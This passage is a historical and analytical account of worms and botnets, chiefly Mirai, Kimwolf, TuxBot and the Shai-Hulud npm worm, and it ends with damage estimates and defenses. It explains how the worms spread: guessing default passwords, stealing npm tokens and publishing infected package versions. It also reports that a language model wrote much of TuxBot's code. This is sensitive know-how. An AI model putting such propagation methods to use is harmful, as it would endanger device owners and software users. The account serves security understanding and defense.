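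Skilled programmers could also sell the security holes they found instead of demonstrating them with worms. By 2007, public companies and criminal groups were both buying newly discovered holes, according to Franklin and colleagues. This explanation works best for worm writers who could find holes themselves. It does not fit Jan de Wit, who made the Anna Kournikova worm with a kit and had no discovery to sell. Nobody seems to have followed a group of worm writers to see how many took legal jobs, turned to crime or grew bored.

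Finally, hobbyist releases may have become less visible without becoming much rarer. Samy Kamkar's MySpace worm of 2005 did not need to infect a computer's operating system, so counts of infected computers would have missed it. By then, professional crime was also drawing attention away from small experiments. Large hobbyist outbreaks became rarer after 2004, but without a count of releases by motive, it is impossible to tell how many hobbyists stopped trying to release worms.

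## How did Mirai and its successors capture cheap devices?

Mirai, a botnet that appeared in August 2016, captured security cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying their factory-set passwords. The three Americans who wrote it, all about 20 years old, used it to knock websites offline and then published its code, which other people have reused since. One descendant, Kimwolf, controlled around two million devices by January 2026, most of them cheap television boxes.

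### How Mirai spread

Like Code Red, Mirai tried Internet addresses at random, looking for devices that answered on Telnet, an old service for logging in to a machine remotely. When a device answered, Mirai tried ten combinations of user name and password, picked from a list of 62. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traced many of the passwords to particular brands of camera, recorder and router. If one combination on the list opened a device and all were equally likely to be picked, each visit had about a one in six chance of success. Random scanning would bring further visits to devices that escaped the first.

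After a successful guess, the infected device sent the new device's address and password to a server. A separate program then logged in, checked the new device's processor type, and installed a matching version of Mirai. The Morris worm ran on only two kinds of computer, but Mirai could infect products from dozens of manufacturers. Once installed, Mirai closed the route it had used to get in and shut down any rival programs it found. Restarting the device removed Mirai but didn't change the password, so the device could be infected again.

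On 1 August a single computer at a US hosting company scanned the Internet for about two hours. Mirai appeared 40 minutes later. Within a minute, 834 devices were scanning. Mirai had infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours.

Mirai's published doubling time is about 76 minutes, roughly twice the 37 minutes usually quoted for Code Red, but it cannot describe the whole first day. Mirai grew from 834 devices to 11,000 in nine minutes, which would have taken almost five hours at that rate. It then took almost 20 hours to reach 64,500, when the published rate implies just over three. Mirai's authors had probably collected targets during the first scan and infected them in one batch.

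Later botnets of this kind also depended on their operators. Griffioen, in *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, recorded 300 million break-in attempts on 7,500 honeypots, machines that pose as vulnerable devices to attract attacks. The data suggested that Mirai and its variants would die out unless their operators continually pushed them. In terms of the epidemic model, each infected device infected, on average, fewer than one other before it was lost. The first days may have been different because fewer rivals were competing for the same devices.

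### How researchers counted the devices

Antonakakis and colleagues observed Mirai through a network telescope of 4.7 million addresses. Every message that opens a connection carries a number that is normally random, but Mirai always set it to the address it was trying to reach. Over seven months, the researchers recorded 116 billion messages with this pattern, compared with about 86 expected by chance.

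These messages came from 55.4 million addresses, more than 90 times the largest number of devices infected at once, because many devices changed address. The researchers therefore counted only devices that were scanning at the start of each hour. By this measure, Mirai controlled 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016, peaked at about 600,000 at the end of November, and fell to about 100,000 by late February 2017, probably in part because some Internet providers acted against it.

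The devices were harder to identify. The researchers checked how infected addresses had responded to a regular survey of the Internet, but only 31.5% of the responses revealed a device's type or manufacturer. Most of the devices they could identify were cameras, recorders and routers.

Akamai, a company that defends websites against attacks, also ran a program that imitated an infected device and collected the operators' commands. It received about 64,000 commands, which the researchers reduced to 15,194 separate attacks after removing repeats.

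### The authors and the Minecraft trade

Paras Jha and Josiah White, who helped create Mirai, ran ProTraf Solutions, a company that sold protection against floods of junk traffic. Some of its business came from Minecraft, which people often play on independently run servers. A popular server can earn more than $50,000 a month, according to *‘Who Is Anna-Senpai Mirai?’ Story Glossary* on journalist Brian Krebs's website, KrebsOnSecurity. Players soon leave a server that keeps going offline, so its owner has good reason to pay for protection.

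KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reported that Jha and White attacked organizations and then either demanded money to stop or tried to sell them protection. Many attacks on Minecraft servers were meant to make the owners switch protection firms, according to PC Gamer's *Internet security expert links massive botnet DDoS attacks to Minecraft disputes*. An executive at ProxyPipe, a rival of ProTraf, said that ProTraf was behind attacks in 2015, the year before Mirai appeared.

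The third author, Dalton Norman, helped find new security holes in devices. The Justice Department announced that all three pleaded guilty in December 2017. Jha also admitted to attacking the network of Rutgers University, where he was a student, between 2014 and 2016. The attacker had taunted the university online and urged it to buy protection.

### Attacks by the authors and by others

In September 2016, Mirai's authors used their botnet to attack Krebs's site with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times as much as the average earlier attack on it. Akamai had been protecting the site for free, but dropped it when the attack began causing problems for paying customers. The site was offline for nearly four days, until a free Google service for journalists took over protecting it.

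OVH, a French hosting company, suffered a larger attack from the same botnet around the same time. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* puts the traffic at nearly 1,000 gigabits per second. OVH's technology chief said the target was a Minecraft server on its network.

On 30 September, Jha posted Mirai's code on a hacking forum. According to the Justice Department, the three men's involvement with the original Mirai ended with this release. The table lists the best-known attacks before and after it.

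| Target | Date in 2016 | Who controlled the botnet |
|---|---|---|
| OVH | From 18 September | Mirai's authors |
| Brian Krebs's site | 21 September | Mirai's authors |
| Dyn | 21 October | Another user of the code |
| Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telephone company | From 31 October | Another user of the code |
| Deutsche Telekom's customers | From 26 November | Daniel Kaye |

The attack on Dyn made Twitter, Netflix, Reddit and other sites hard to reach for much of a day, because Dyn ran part of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the botnet responsible shared no command servers with the one that had attacked Krebs and OVH, though many accounts attribute the Dyn attack to Mirai's creators.

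Whoever attacked Dyn was probably targeting game companies. The attacked addresses were linked to Sony's PlayStation network, and between these attacks the same botnet attacked Xbox Live and companies that host games. The other sites were affected because they also used Dyn.

The Deutsche Telekom outage was also unintended. Kaye, a British man, was using a version of Mirai that entered home routers through a flaw in their remote-management system. According to KrebsOnSecurity, his attempt failed but still cut off almost a million customers.

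After the release, Jha and Norman built another botnet of more than 100,000 devices, mainly home routers in the United States. They used it to generate fake clicks on advertisements, which brought in about 200 bitcoin, then worth over $180,000.

### Why publishing the code mattered

Everyone who received ILOVEYOU got its source code, but Mirai's release provided everything needed to run a botnet business, including the command server and the program that installed Mirai on new devices. Within days, several Mirai botnets were competing. By February 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues had identified 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure with each other, although one operator could have run more than one group.

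The new operators did not need to improve the code. The group that attacked Dyn drew the most traffic in the researchers' data, yet the samples linked to it showed no sign of further development. Another group kept adding passwords but ranked 19th of the 33 groups. One operator ordered an attack on every IPv4 address at once, which would have spread the traffic too thinly to do much harm.

Operators rented botnets to people who could not run their own. According to McAfee's *Mirai Botnet Creates Army of IoT Orcs*, they offered up to 100,000 devices for less than $0.08 each.

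All the new botnets competed for the same weak devices, so at first the number of operators grew much faster than the number of infections. Operators also attacked one another's command servers. Infections rose sharply only in late November, when some versions began to exploit the router flaw. The often-quoted peak of 600,000 infections came two months after the release and was at least twice the size of the botnet Mirai's creators had built.

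The release also made Mirai much harder to get rid of, because anyone could start a new botnet with the published code. Arresting Mirai's creators could have ended the original botnet, if these botnets die out when their operators stop pushing them, but it wouldn't have prevented others from starting new ones. Hackread's *Mirai Malware Evolves into Hundreds of Variants Driving Botnet Growth* cites figures from the monitoring organization Spamhaus showing that botnet activity rose by 26% in the first half of 2025 and 24% in the second. These figures cover all botnets, though Hackread attributes much of the growth to Mirai's descendants.

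### Aisuru and Kimwolf

*Kimwolf*, from the French news site Clubic, describes the Kimwolf botnet as a Mirai variant. ThaiCERT's *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* (2026) adds that Kimwolf branched off from Aisuru, another large botnet of household devices.

Mirai could reach only devices that accepted connections from the open Internet. Home routers block most such connections, which protects the devices behind them. Kimwolf could reach devices behind the router, including digital photo frames and television boxes, by exploiting weaknesses in residential proxy services. These services relay a customer's traffic through somebody else's home connection. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) explained that the software for this often comes hidden in phone apps and games.

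In December 2025 the Chinese security company XLab reported that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices. The following month the company Synthient put the number above two million. Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* (2026) gives "more than one million". The estimates may differ partly because of when and how the devices were counted. A device whose IP address changes can be counted more than once, as happened with Mirai.

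US prosecutors say that attacks linked to Kimwolf reached nearly 30 terabits per second, a record and about 48 times the size of the attack on Krebs's site. More than 175,000 devices took part in the earlier attack, each sending about 3.6 megabits per second on average. If all two million of Kimwolf's devices took part in the record attack, each sent about 15 megabits per second on average, and most of the increase came from having eleven times as many devices, with the rest from faster ones. If fewer took part, each sent more on average.

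The number of attacks is less clear. ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025) reports that XLab observed 1.7 billion attack commands in three days, whereas prosecutors allege just over 25,000 in total. XLab may have counted each command once for every device that received it. If so, 1.7 billion commands across 1.8 million devices would be about 940 separate commands in three days, which is much easier to reconcile with the prosecutors' figure.

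On 19 March 2026 the United States and its partners seized the infrastructure of Kimwolf, Aisuru and two rival botnets, JackSkid and Mossad, which together had infected more than three million devices. Canadian police arrested Jacob Butler, a 23-year-old from Ottawa, on 20 May, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026). US prosecutors accuse him of running Kimwolf and renting it to criminals.

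### TuxBot, a botnet written with a language model

In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a botnet program called TuxBot v3 Evolution. Its developer had borrowed features from Aisuru and other botnets and used a language model to write large parts of the code. *TuxBot v3* (Paganini, 2026) reports that 61 source files still contained the model's warning that the code was only for education and authorized security research.

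TuxBot was designed to support 17 processor types and to receive orders through several channels, so that an operator who lost one could keep control. But several functions in the samples did not work, according to SC Media's *New TuxBot v3 Evolution IoT botnet framework shows signs of AI development*.

The developer probably did not read the code closely, since even a quick look would have revealed a warning repeated in 61 files. The model may have let someone assemble a program too complex for them to check, but we cannot tell from the samples alone how much the developer could have written unaided, or how many devices TuxBot infected. Faulty functions could have limited its spread, but perhaps only until somebody fixed them, as with Code Red.

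### Shai-Hulud and the software supply chain

Shai-Hulud, which appeared in September 2025, spread among professional programmers instead of household devices. It used npm, a public library of ready-made JavaScript code packages. People call it a worm, but it also resembles a virus because it inserts itself into existing packages and runs when somebody installs one.

Shai-Hulud searched a programmer's computer for a token, a digital key that lets its holder publish on npm. If it found one, it copied itself into the 20 most popular packages the token could change and published them as new versions. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) explained that it also posted stolen passwords and keys publicly under the name Shai-Hulud, after the sandworms in the novel *Dune*. One stolen token could expose everyone who installed the next version of a popular package. In the 1980s, Cohen had found that sharing was similarly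 concentrated in a few accounts.

A second wave began on 21 November 2025, and defenders took three days to detect it. According to BeyondMachines, it used more than 350 programmers' accounts, and estimates of the number of infected packages range from 492 to 1,000. Hackread's *19,000 Repos Hit* reported that the affected packages had a combined 132 million downloads a month. That figure measures their normal popularity, not the number of computers that installed an infected version.

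On 11 May 2026 attackers hijacked the automated release process of TanStack, a popular family of packages, without needing a stolen token, and the project's own system published the infected versions. Unit 42 called a May wave the first to produce malicious npm packages with valid proof of origin, which is supposed to show that a package comes from its project. OpenAI was among the companies that confirmed they had been exposed, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*.

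Akamai reported that copies of the worm's source code appeared online the next day. Unit 42 attributed the May waves to a group called TeamPCP, but warned that any competent attacker could now repeat them. As with Mirai, publishing the code made it harder to tell who was responsible for later attacks.

Another wave followed on 4 August. The security company Aikido counted at least 868 infected packages across 1,381 versions, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. Sonatype's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* puts the number of versions at 2,225. Neither figure measures how many people installed the packages.

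### Why cheap devices stay vulnerable

The owner of an infected camera usually doesn't know about the infection and has no motive to remove it, whereas a programmer who learns that a token has been stolen can cancel it and has an obvious reason to do so. Most of Mirai's devices scanned at less than 250 bytes per second, about one six-thousandth of Slammer's rate, so the camera kept working and the home connection hardly slowed down. Even during an attack, the targeted website suffered most of the harm.

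The manufacturer suffers little of the harm either. Safer passwords and years of updates cost money, and a buyer choosing between two cheap cameras can compare their prices but not their security. The device may also stay in use long after the manufacturer stops supporting it. Antonakakis and colleagues found infected products even from some of the world's largest electronics makers.

Even a responsible manufacturer may be unable to reach the owner. Household devices often have no screen to show a warning, and there is no public record of who owns them. Antonakakis and colleagues recommended automatic updates. These worked for Deutsche Telekom, which could repair its routers quickly with little effort from customers, although some routers may have needed a restart first.

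Microsoft could protect a large share of the world's personal computers with its 2004 update to Windows XP. No single company can do the same for household devices, because they come from many manufacturers that use different software and sell in different countries.

Unofficial television boxes are even worse. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that many arrive with malicious software already installed, so their owners cannot rely on the supplier to make them safe. Seizing Kimwolf's command servers took the devices away from its operators, but the boxes remained just as easy for others to infect.

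## How much damage did these releases do?

Most of the damage was lost working time, and nobody has measured it well. Published estimates run from $100,000 for the Morris worm to tens of billions of dollars for later mass-mailing worms, but the largest figures come from two consulting firms that kept their models secret. There are better records of particular services that failed, such as cash machines and an emergency call center. Most of these failures were short, and no investigation appears to have established that a worm released by an individual caused a death.

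### Estimates from Morris to MyDoom

The Harvard researcher's range for the Morris worm, $100,000 to $10 million, was so wide because nobody knew how many machines were infected or how much time each site had spent on them. The low end is almost certainly too low, because two sites alone estimated their losses at a total of $172,500. Hoy and colleagues report that NASA's Ames Research Center estimated $72,500 and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory $100,000, mainly in staff time.

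When David Smith pleaded guilty, he agreed that Melissa had caused more than $80 million in damage. No trial tested this figure. The federal sentencing guidelines of the time put all losses above $80 million in their top bracket, so the figure may reflect that threshold rather than victims' actual losses.

The estimates in the billions came mostly from Computer Economics, a Californian firm, and mi2g, a British one. *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (Cashell, Jackson and colleagues, 2004), a report for the US Congress, compared the two firms' figures for individual outbreaks. The table gives some of these figures in billions of dollars.

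| Worm | Computer Economics | mi2g |
|---|---|---|
| Melissa (1999) | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| ILOVEYOU (2000) | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| Code Red (2001) | 2.75 | 2.62 |
| Klez (2002) | 0.75 | 14.89 |
| Slammer (2003) | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Sobig (2003) | 1.10 | 30.91 |

mi2g's damage estimate for Sobig is 28 times its rival's. Cashell and colleagues suggest that the firms may have defined some outbreaks differently, for example by counting several attacks as one.

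Where the two firms' estimates agree, they may not be independent. Their figures for ILOVEYOU are identical, and mi2g's figure for Code Red, $2.62 billion, is the same one Computer Economics had published earlier in *Malicious Code Attacks Had $13.2 Billion Economic Impact in 2001*. Two separate calculations of something so uncertain would be unlikely to match to the nearest $10 million.

The firms also seem to have disagreed about MyDoom, which appeared in 2004. A message in NANOG's *Worst cast worm damage estimates* quotes mi2g's damage estimate of $22.6 billion. But according to InformationWeek's *Losses From Viruses Reach 5-Year High Swell*, which drew on research by Computer Economics, no attack that year cost more than ILOVEYOU. The mi2g estimate is at least two and a half times the maximum this implies.

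### How the totals are built

The basic method of estimating damage is to multiply the number of infected machines by the hours spent on each and the cost of an hour. Many estimates add the working time users lost.

For Code Red, Computer Economics took a "consensus" number of machines from news reports and expert analyses, according to IT World Canada's *One costly worm*. The accuracy of that count depends partly on the reporters' sources. Computer Economics then applied an average clean-up cost per server, based on earlier data that ranged from $300 to more than $1,000.

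Computerworld New Zealand's *Study* reported an early version of the estimate, which assumed 760,000 infected computers. It put repair work at $1.29 billion and lost productivity at $716 million, or about $2,640 per computer in total. Moore and colleagues had counted 359,000 infected machines on 19 July. Cleaning those at $300 to $1,000 each would have cost between $108 million and $359 million. That range is far below $1.29 billion, though it leaves out Code Red II, a separate worm that appeared in August and left a backdoor on the machines it infected.

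The firm later raised its total to $2.6 billion, including $1.5 billion in lost productivity, according to Pinsent Masons' *Code Red cost $2.6 billion worldwide*. That leaves about $1.1 billion for repairs, less than the $1.29 billion that the earlier estimate treated as already spent, so the firm must have changed its assumptions.

Lost productivity is the weakest part of these totals. Cashell and colleagues point out that it generally adds no cost in dollars, because employers would have paid the same wages anyway. An office worker without e-mail for a morning may do other work and answer the messages after lunch. A customer who cannot place an order may come back the next day. The loss is real if a worker misses a deadline or a customer buys elsewhere, but multiplying lost hours by wages cannot show how often that happened.

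The $8.75 billion estimate for ILOVEYOU has a similar problem. It works out to $17,500 for each of the half a million computers reported to CERT, which is implausible for a worm that most organizations removed within days. The unsourced count of 45 million computers gives a more believable $194 each.

### A tenfold error from one assumption

In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, Anderson, Barton and colleagues describe Bredolab, a botnet that Dutch police took down in 2010. The evidence suggests it infected around 3 million machines, not the 30 million it was said to have infected in about two years. Such overestimates usually come from counting Internet addresses instead of machines.

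Suppose that each infection cost the owner one hour and that an hour is worth $20. The two counts then give

30,000,000 × 1 × $20 = $600 million

3,000,000 × 1 × $20 = $60 million.

The only difference is the assumption that each address belongs to a different machine. The method multiplies its inputs, so errors in them multiply too. If the true time per machine were 20 minutes instead of an hour, the total would fall to $20 million, one-thirtieth of the first figure. This thirtyfold difference is about as large as the gap between the two firms' estimates for Sobig.

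### Errors in surveys

When losses are estimated from surveys of victims, a few answers can dominate the result. Florêncio and Herley, in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, consider a survey of 1,000 people who represent a population of 200 million. Every dollar a respondent claims to have lost adds $200,000 to the national total, so one person who claims $50,000 adds $10 billion.

Errors in reported losses don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero but there is no limit to how much someone can exaggerate. In a 2006 survey of identity theft, analysts discarded two answers out of nearly 5,000. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated losses, tripling the total. Losses from rare crimes are even harder to measure. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% routinely invent answers, as much as half of the reported losses could be false.

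Florêncio and Herley studied consumer surveys of identity theft and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords), not estimates of worm damage. But Computer Economics also scaled up data from its clients and other organizations to the whole world, so a few unusual answers could have had a similar effect on its estimates.

Other errors make the figures too low. In a 2003 survey by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI, 75% of the organizations reported financial losses from computer crime, but only 47% could quantify them. Companies also have reasons to hide an attack, since disclosure can frighten customers, lead to lawsuits and lower the share price. Cashell and colleagues therefore conclude that the survey understated its respondents' losses by an unknown amount.

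Even the trend is uncertain. Between 1997 and 2003, annual losses doubled according to the survey, roughly quadrupled according to Computer Economics, and rose about a hundredfold according to mi2g. The three measured different things, but their estimates differ too much for anyone to say how fast damage was growing. Both firms sold security services, so they stood to gain if customers believed the threat was large.

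### Costs that continue between outbreaks

Anderson and colleagues divide the cost of computer crime into direct losses to victims, indirect losses to society, and the cost of defense. They count the cost of cleaning up machines in a botnet as an indirect loss, because criminals may use the same machines for many crimes.

Defense can cost much more than the criminals earn. One botnet sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners roughly $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion. If a third of that spending was due to this botnet, defending against it cost more than 120 times what it earned.

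Anderson and colleagues estimate that companies worldwide spend $10 billion a year on general defenses, but warn that only the order of magnitude is probably right. Nobody can attribute this spending to a particular worm, and companies would need much of it even in a year without a large outbreak. The estimate for policing is $400 million. Anderson and colleagues recommend spending less on precautions such as antivirus software and more on catching offenders. Schneier (2019) reports in *The Cost of Cybercrime* that a follow-up reached broadly the same conclusion.

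Cleaning an ordinary computer can be cheap. A German call center cost about €2 million to set up and run for a year, and told 315,518 people that their computers were infected. The cost per person was just over €6, partly because most of them used an automatic tool and fewer than 1% needed help by telephone. This figure excludes the owners' time, and repairing a company's server would cost more.

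### Services that failed

Slammer caused some of the best-documented failures, although it had no payload. It reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, which nobody had targeted, through a contractor's connection that bypassed the plant's firewall. Its traffic disabled a display of safety measurements for nearly five hours and another monitoring computer for about six. The reactor had been shut down for almost a year for repairs, and older analog instruments still worked, so the worm did not endanger the public.

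The same weekend, most of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines could not serve customers for a time. Emergency dispatchers in Bellevue, near Seattle, lost the use of their computers and recorded calls on paper.

In May 2004, Sasser disabled the electronic maps at British coastguard stations, and staff used paper charts until the system was working again. It also delayed check-in at British Airways. Delta Air Lines cancelled flights around the same time, and many accounts blame Sasser, but that link is less certain.

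Christopher Maxwell's botnet probably came closest to causing serious injury when it disrupted a Seattle hospital in 2005. According to prosecutors, computers in the intensive care unit shut down, doctors' pagers stopped working and operating room doors would not open. Staff switched to backup systems, and no patient was reported harmed.

Investigators also considered whether worms had contributed to the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Blaster had appeared three days earlier. A joint task force of the two governments found no evidence that worms or viruses had significantly affected the power system. It blamed causes including overgrown trees and a faulty alarm system at FirstEnergy, the company that owned Davis-Besse.

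No death has been established, but this is only moderately reassuring. A slow ambulance or a delayed test result can contribute to a death that nobody traces to a computer fault, and nobody seems to have compared death rates before and during these outbreaks. Still, someone would probably have noticed a large number of deaths. In the known cases, people could fall back on paper, analog instruments or another machine.

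### Why most payloads were mild

One common explanation is that a worm can't spread from a host it has destroyed. In the epidemic model, wiping a machine has the same effect as removing it from the outbreak. But a fast worm could keep growing if it waited briefly before wiping each machine. Code Red would need to wait just over 33 minutes, and Slammer 14 seconds.

This explanation therefore works better for slow viruses than for fast worms. Slammer infected nearly every vulnerable machine within ten minutes, so a payload that started an hour later would not have slowed it. Melissa sent its messages as soon as someone opened the infected document, and after that it no longer needed that computer to spread by e-mail.

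Morris, Samy Kamkar and botnet operators had nothing to gain by wiping a stranger's disk. Morris wanted his worm to stay hidden, Kamkar wanted to look popular, and botnet operators needed working machines to make money. ILOVEYOU did overwrite files, but mainly with copies of itself.

Some authors wanted to cause damage but failed through incompetence. Blaster, for example, attacked the wrong web address. Incompetence cannot explain why so many worms contained no destructive code, however, because deleting files is much easier than writing a program that spreads.

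### CIH and Witty

Chen Ing-hau, a student in Taiwan, wrote the CIH virus in 1998. It attached itself to programs for Windows 95 and 98 and spread quietly until 26 April 1999, when it overwrote the beginning of the hard disk. On some models it also overwrote the chip that holds the computer's start-up instructions, and the computer would not start again until somebody replaced or reprogrammed the chip.

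South Korea and Turkey were among the countries CIH hit hardest. Estimates for South Korea range from a few hundred thousand computers to about a million, and are no more reliable than other counts of the time. Many people almost certainly lost files permanently, because few households kept backups. The virus had been circulating for months and antivirus programs could already detect it, so most victims had no such program or had not updated it.

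Witty was destructive from the start. It appeared in March 2004, about a day after the public announcement of the flaw it exploited in Internet Security Systems' firewall software. Each copy sent itself to 20,000 random addresses, overwrote a small, randomly chosen part of the disk, and repeated the cycle until the machine crashed. It infected about 12,000 machines, almost all the vulnerable ones, within about 45 minutes.

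The machines that the Witty worm infected belonged to people who had installed security software and had only about a day to patch it. Nobody has publicly identified Witty's author, so it is uncertain whether an individual wrote it. Witty did relatively little total damage because few people used the vulnerable software. A similar worm that exploited a flaw in Windows itself could have destroyed data on far more machines.

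### The worst case and NotPetya

In 2004, security researchers Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson estimated the damage from the worst worm they considered plausible, one that would attack services that most Windows computers ran and carry a highly destructive payload. *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (Bekker, 2004) puts their estimate at about $50 billion for the United States alone. A message on the NANOG list gives the range as $52 billion to $103 billion. The researchers wanted to help society judge how seriously to take the threat and how much to invest in countering it.

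Weaver and Paxson also multiplied the number of machines by a cost for each, so their estimate has some of the weaknesses of the commercial ones. Bekker calls their calculation crude. But they published their assumptions, and they were estimating the damage a worm could do rather than claiming to have measured past damage. Even if their worst-case estimate was five times too high, the cost to the United States would still be $10 billion, more than Computer Economics' worldwide figure for ILOVEYOU.

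NotPetya, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, came closer to this scenario than any worm known to come from an individual. In June 2017 its operators distributed it through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. Inside a company's network, it spread by exploiting a flaw in Windows file sharing and by using stolen passwords, which let it reach even computers where the flaw had been patched. It made files unreadable and demanded a ransom, but victims had no practical way to recover their data by paying.

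The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. Part of this total has better support than the older estimates, because large companies reported their own losses. Merck reported about $870 million, FedEx $400 million and the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million. Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, so it lost up to roughly $6,100 per machine. Most of that was lost business, since ships and port terminals could not run normally without the computers.

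NotPetya still fell well short of the worst case. Its operators released it through software used mainly in Ukraine, and it spread mostly inside the networks of companies that did business there. Microsoft had also patched the file-sharing flaw three months earlier, whereas the most dangerous worm would use a flaw that had no patch.

An individual could have obtained some of NotPetya's most important parts. The code for attacking Windows file sharing had leaked from the US National Security Agency and been public for about ten weeks, and a tool for extracting passwords was free to download. Taking over the accounting program's updates required a separate break-in, and it is less clear how many individuals could have done that.

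## What brought outbreaks under control?

Defenders rarely stopped a fast worm while it was spreading. Slammer had infected almost every machine it could before most sites blocked its traffic, and Code Red stopped at midnight because its author had programmed it to. Most of the measures that worked took longer. Software companies issued patches and changed risky settings, security researchers and police cut botnets off from their operators, and Internet providers pushed customers to clean up their devices.

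### Patches that owners had not installed

Many of the best-known worms exploited a hole that Microsoft had already patched. The table shows how long owners had to install each patch. It includes WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom in May 2017. The US and British governments attribute WannaCry to North Korea, so it is weak evidence of what individuals can do, but it tested the same defenses.

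| Worm | Days from patch to outbreak | Infected machines |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red (2001) | 31 | 359,000 |
| Slammer (2003) | 185 | at least 75,000 |
| Blaster (2003) | 26 | at least 100,000 |
| Sasser (2004) | 17 | no reliable count |
| Conficker (2008) | 29 | more than 5 million |
| WannaCry (2017) | 59 | more than 200,000 |

Slammer's total is also a rough count of the unpatched machines it could reach, so at least 75,000 were still vulnerable six months after the patch came out. One reason was that many owners did not know they had Microsoft's database software, because it came built into other products. These totals cannot show what share of owners had installed each patch.

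The share of machines patched is better known for Conficker, a worm that built a botnet of Windows computers from November 2008. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security. In the epidemic model, patching 70% of machines more than triples a worm's doubling time, but the other 30% can still sustain an outbreak.

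Owners did not patch their machines any faster once a worm was in the news. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, reports that owners took 16 days to patch most of the machines vulnerable to Code Red, and that thousands were still vulnerable six weeks later.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) compares Conficker infections per vulnerable Windows user across countries and finds a strong link with software piracy. Other things being equal, countries with high piracy rates had 5.5 times as many infections at the peak as countries with low rates. Microsoft offered security updates for pirated copies too, but their users often turned updates off for fear that one would disable their software. A comparison between countries can't prove that missing updates caused the difference, but that explanation fits the way Conficker spread.

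### Safer defaults

A safer default setting protects people who never think about patches. In June 2000, a month after ILOVEYOU, Microsoft issued an Outlook update that blocked attachments that could run as programs. It also made Outlook ask the user before letting another program read the address book or send mail. Either change would have interrupted ILOVEYOU, but at first people had to download the update themselves. Eight months later, the Anna Kournikova worm spread among people who hadn't installed it.

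Microsoft built the protection into the next version of Outlook as a default, which closed the route that Melissa and ILOVEYOU had used. MyDoom and Netsky still spread widely in 2004 because they carried their own code for sending mail without Outlook and could travel inside compressed files that the filter did not block.

The firewall that Microsoft switched on in Windows XP in August 2004 seems to have had a more lasting effect. *Know Your Enemy* (Leder and Werner, 2009) calls 2003 and 2004 the big years of network worms and says no similar worm appeared until Conficker, about four years later. Among the smaller outbreaks in between, Zotob disrupted several large companies in August 2005, but it spread mainly among computers running the older Windows 2000. The timing supports the firewall as an explanation, though the shift to profit happened around the same time.

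Conficker got around the firewall partly by spreading inside company networks, where computers accept connections from one another to share files. Its second version also copied itself onto USB drives and used a Windows feature that could start a program when somebody plugged a drive in. In February 2011 Microsoft distributed an update that switched this feature off for USB drives on older versions of Windows. A few months later, Microsoft reported that infections by programs using the feature had fallen by more than half.

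### How quickly a filter must act

If owners don't patch in time, network operators can try to block the worm's traffic. Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated this defense against a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine making ten attempts per second to infect others. They called a defense completely effective if it kept infections to 1% of the vulnerable machines for 24 hours in 95% of the runs.

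Researchers compared two methods of containing a worm. Address blocking blacklists each infected machine so that others ignore its traffic. Content filtering blocks any message that contains the worm's code, whoever sends it. Address blocking worked only if it reacted within 20 minutes of each infection, whereas content filtering could start as late as two hours into the outbreak.

The 20-minute limit follows from the epidemic model. A machine in the simulation finds its next victim after an average of

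2^32 / (10 × 360,000) ≈ 1,193 seconds,

or just under 20 minutes. If the blacklist reacts sooner than that, each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average and the outbreak dies out. Content filtering needs only one sample of the worm, so it can start later and still stop every copy at once. It loses this advantage if the worm rewrites itself so that each copy looks different.

Faster worms leave much less time to respond. To hold infections to 10% when a worm made 100 attempts per second, address blocking had to work within three minutes and content filtering within 18. At 1,000 attempts per second, content filtering had two minutes. With its smaller vulnerable population, Slammer grew as fast as a simulated worm making about 830 attempts per second, so filters would have had to stop it within two or three minutes.

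These limits assume that everyone takes part and learns of the worm immediately. In a more realistic simulation, filtering against the Code Red-like worm started after two hours, and only some networks took part. When 75% of networks filtered their own customers' traffic, the worm could still infect more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filtering by the 40 largest networks kept infections below 5%, because most traffic between other networks passes through them. A worm ten times as fast still infected at least 18% when the 100 largest networks filtered, however quickly they reacted, because it could spread over the few routes they didn't cover.

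During the Code Red outbreak, administrators set up filters by hand. Moore and colleagues found that the filters gave parts of the Internet limited protection but did not halt the worm. They also discuss a proposal to limit how many new machines a computer may contact per second. If every computer had such a limit, a worm could spread up to ten times more slowly, but its growth would still be exponential. Microsoft included a limit of this kind in the 2004 update to Windows XP.

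### The WannaCry kill switch

WannaCry is the clearest case of a fast outbreak that somebody stopped partway, though he did so accidentally. The worm entered computers through the same flaw in Windows file sharing that NotPetya used a month later. On 12 May 2017 it reached about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, which cancelled thousands of appointments.

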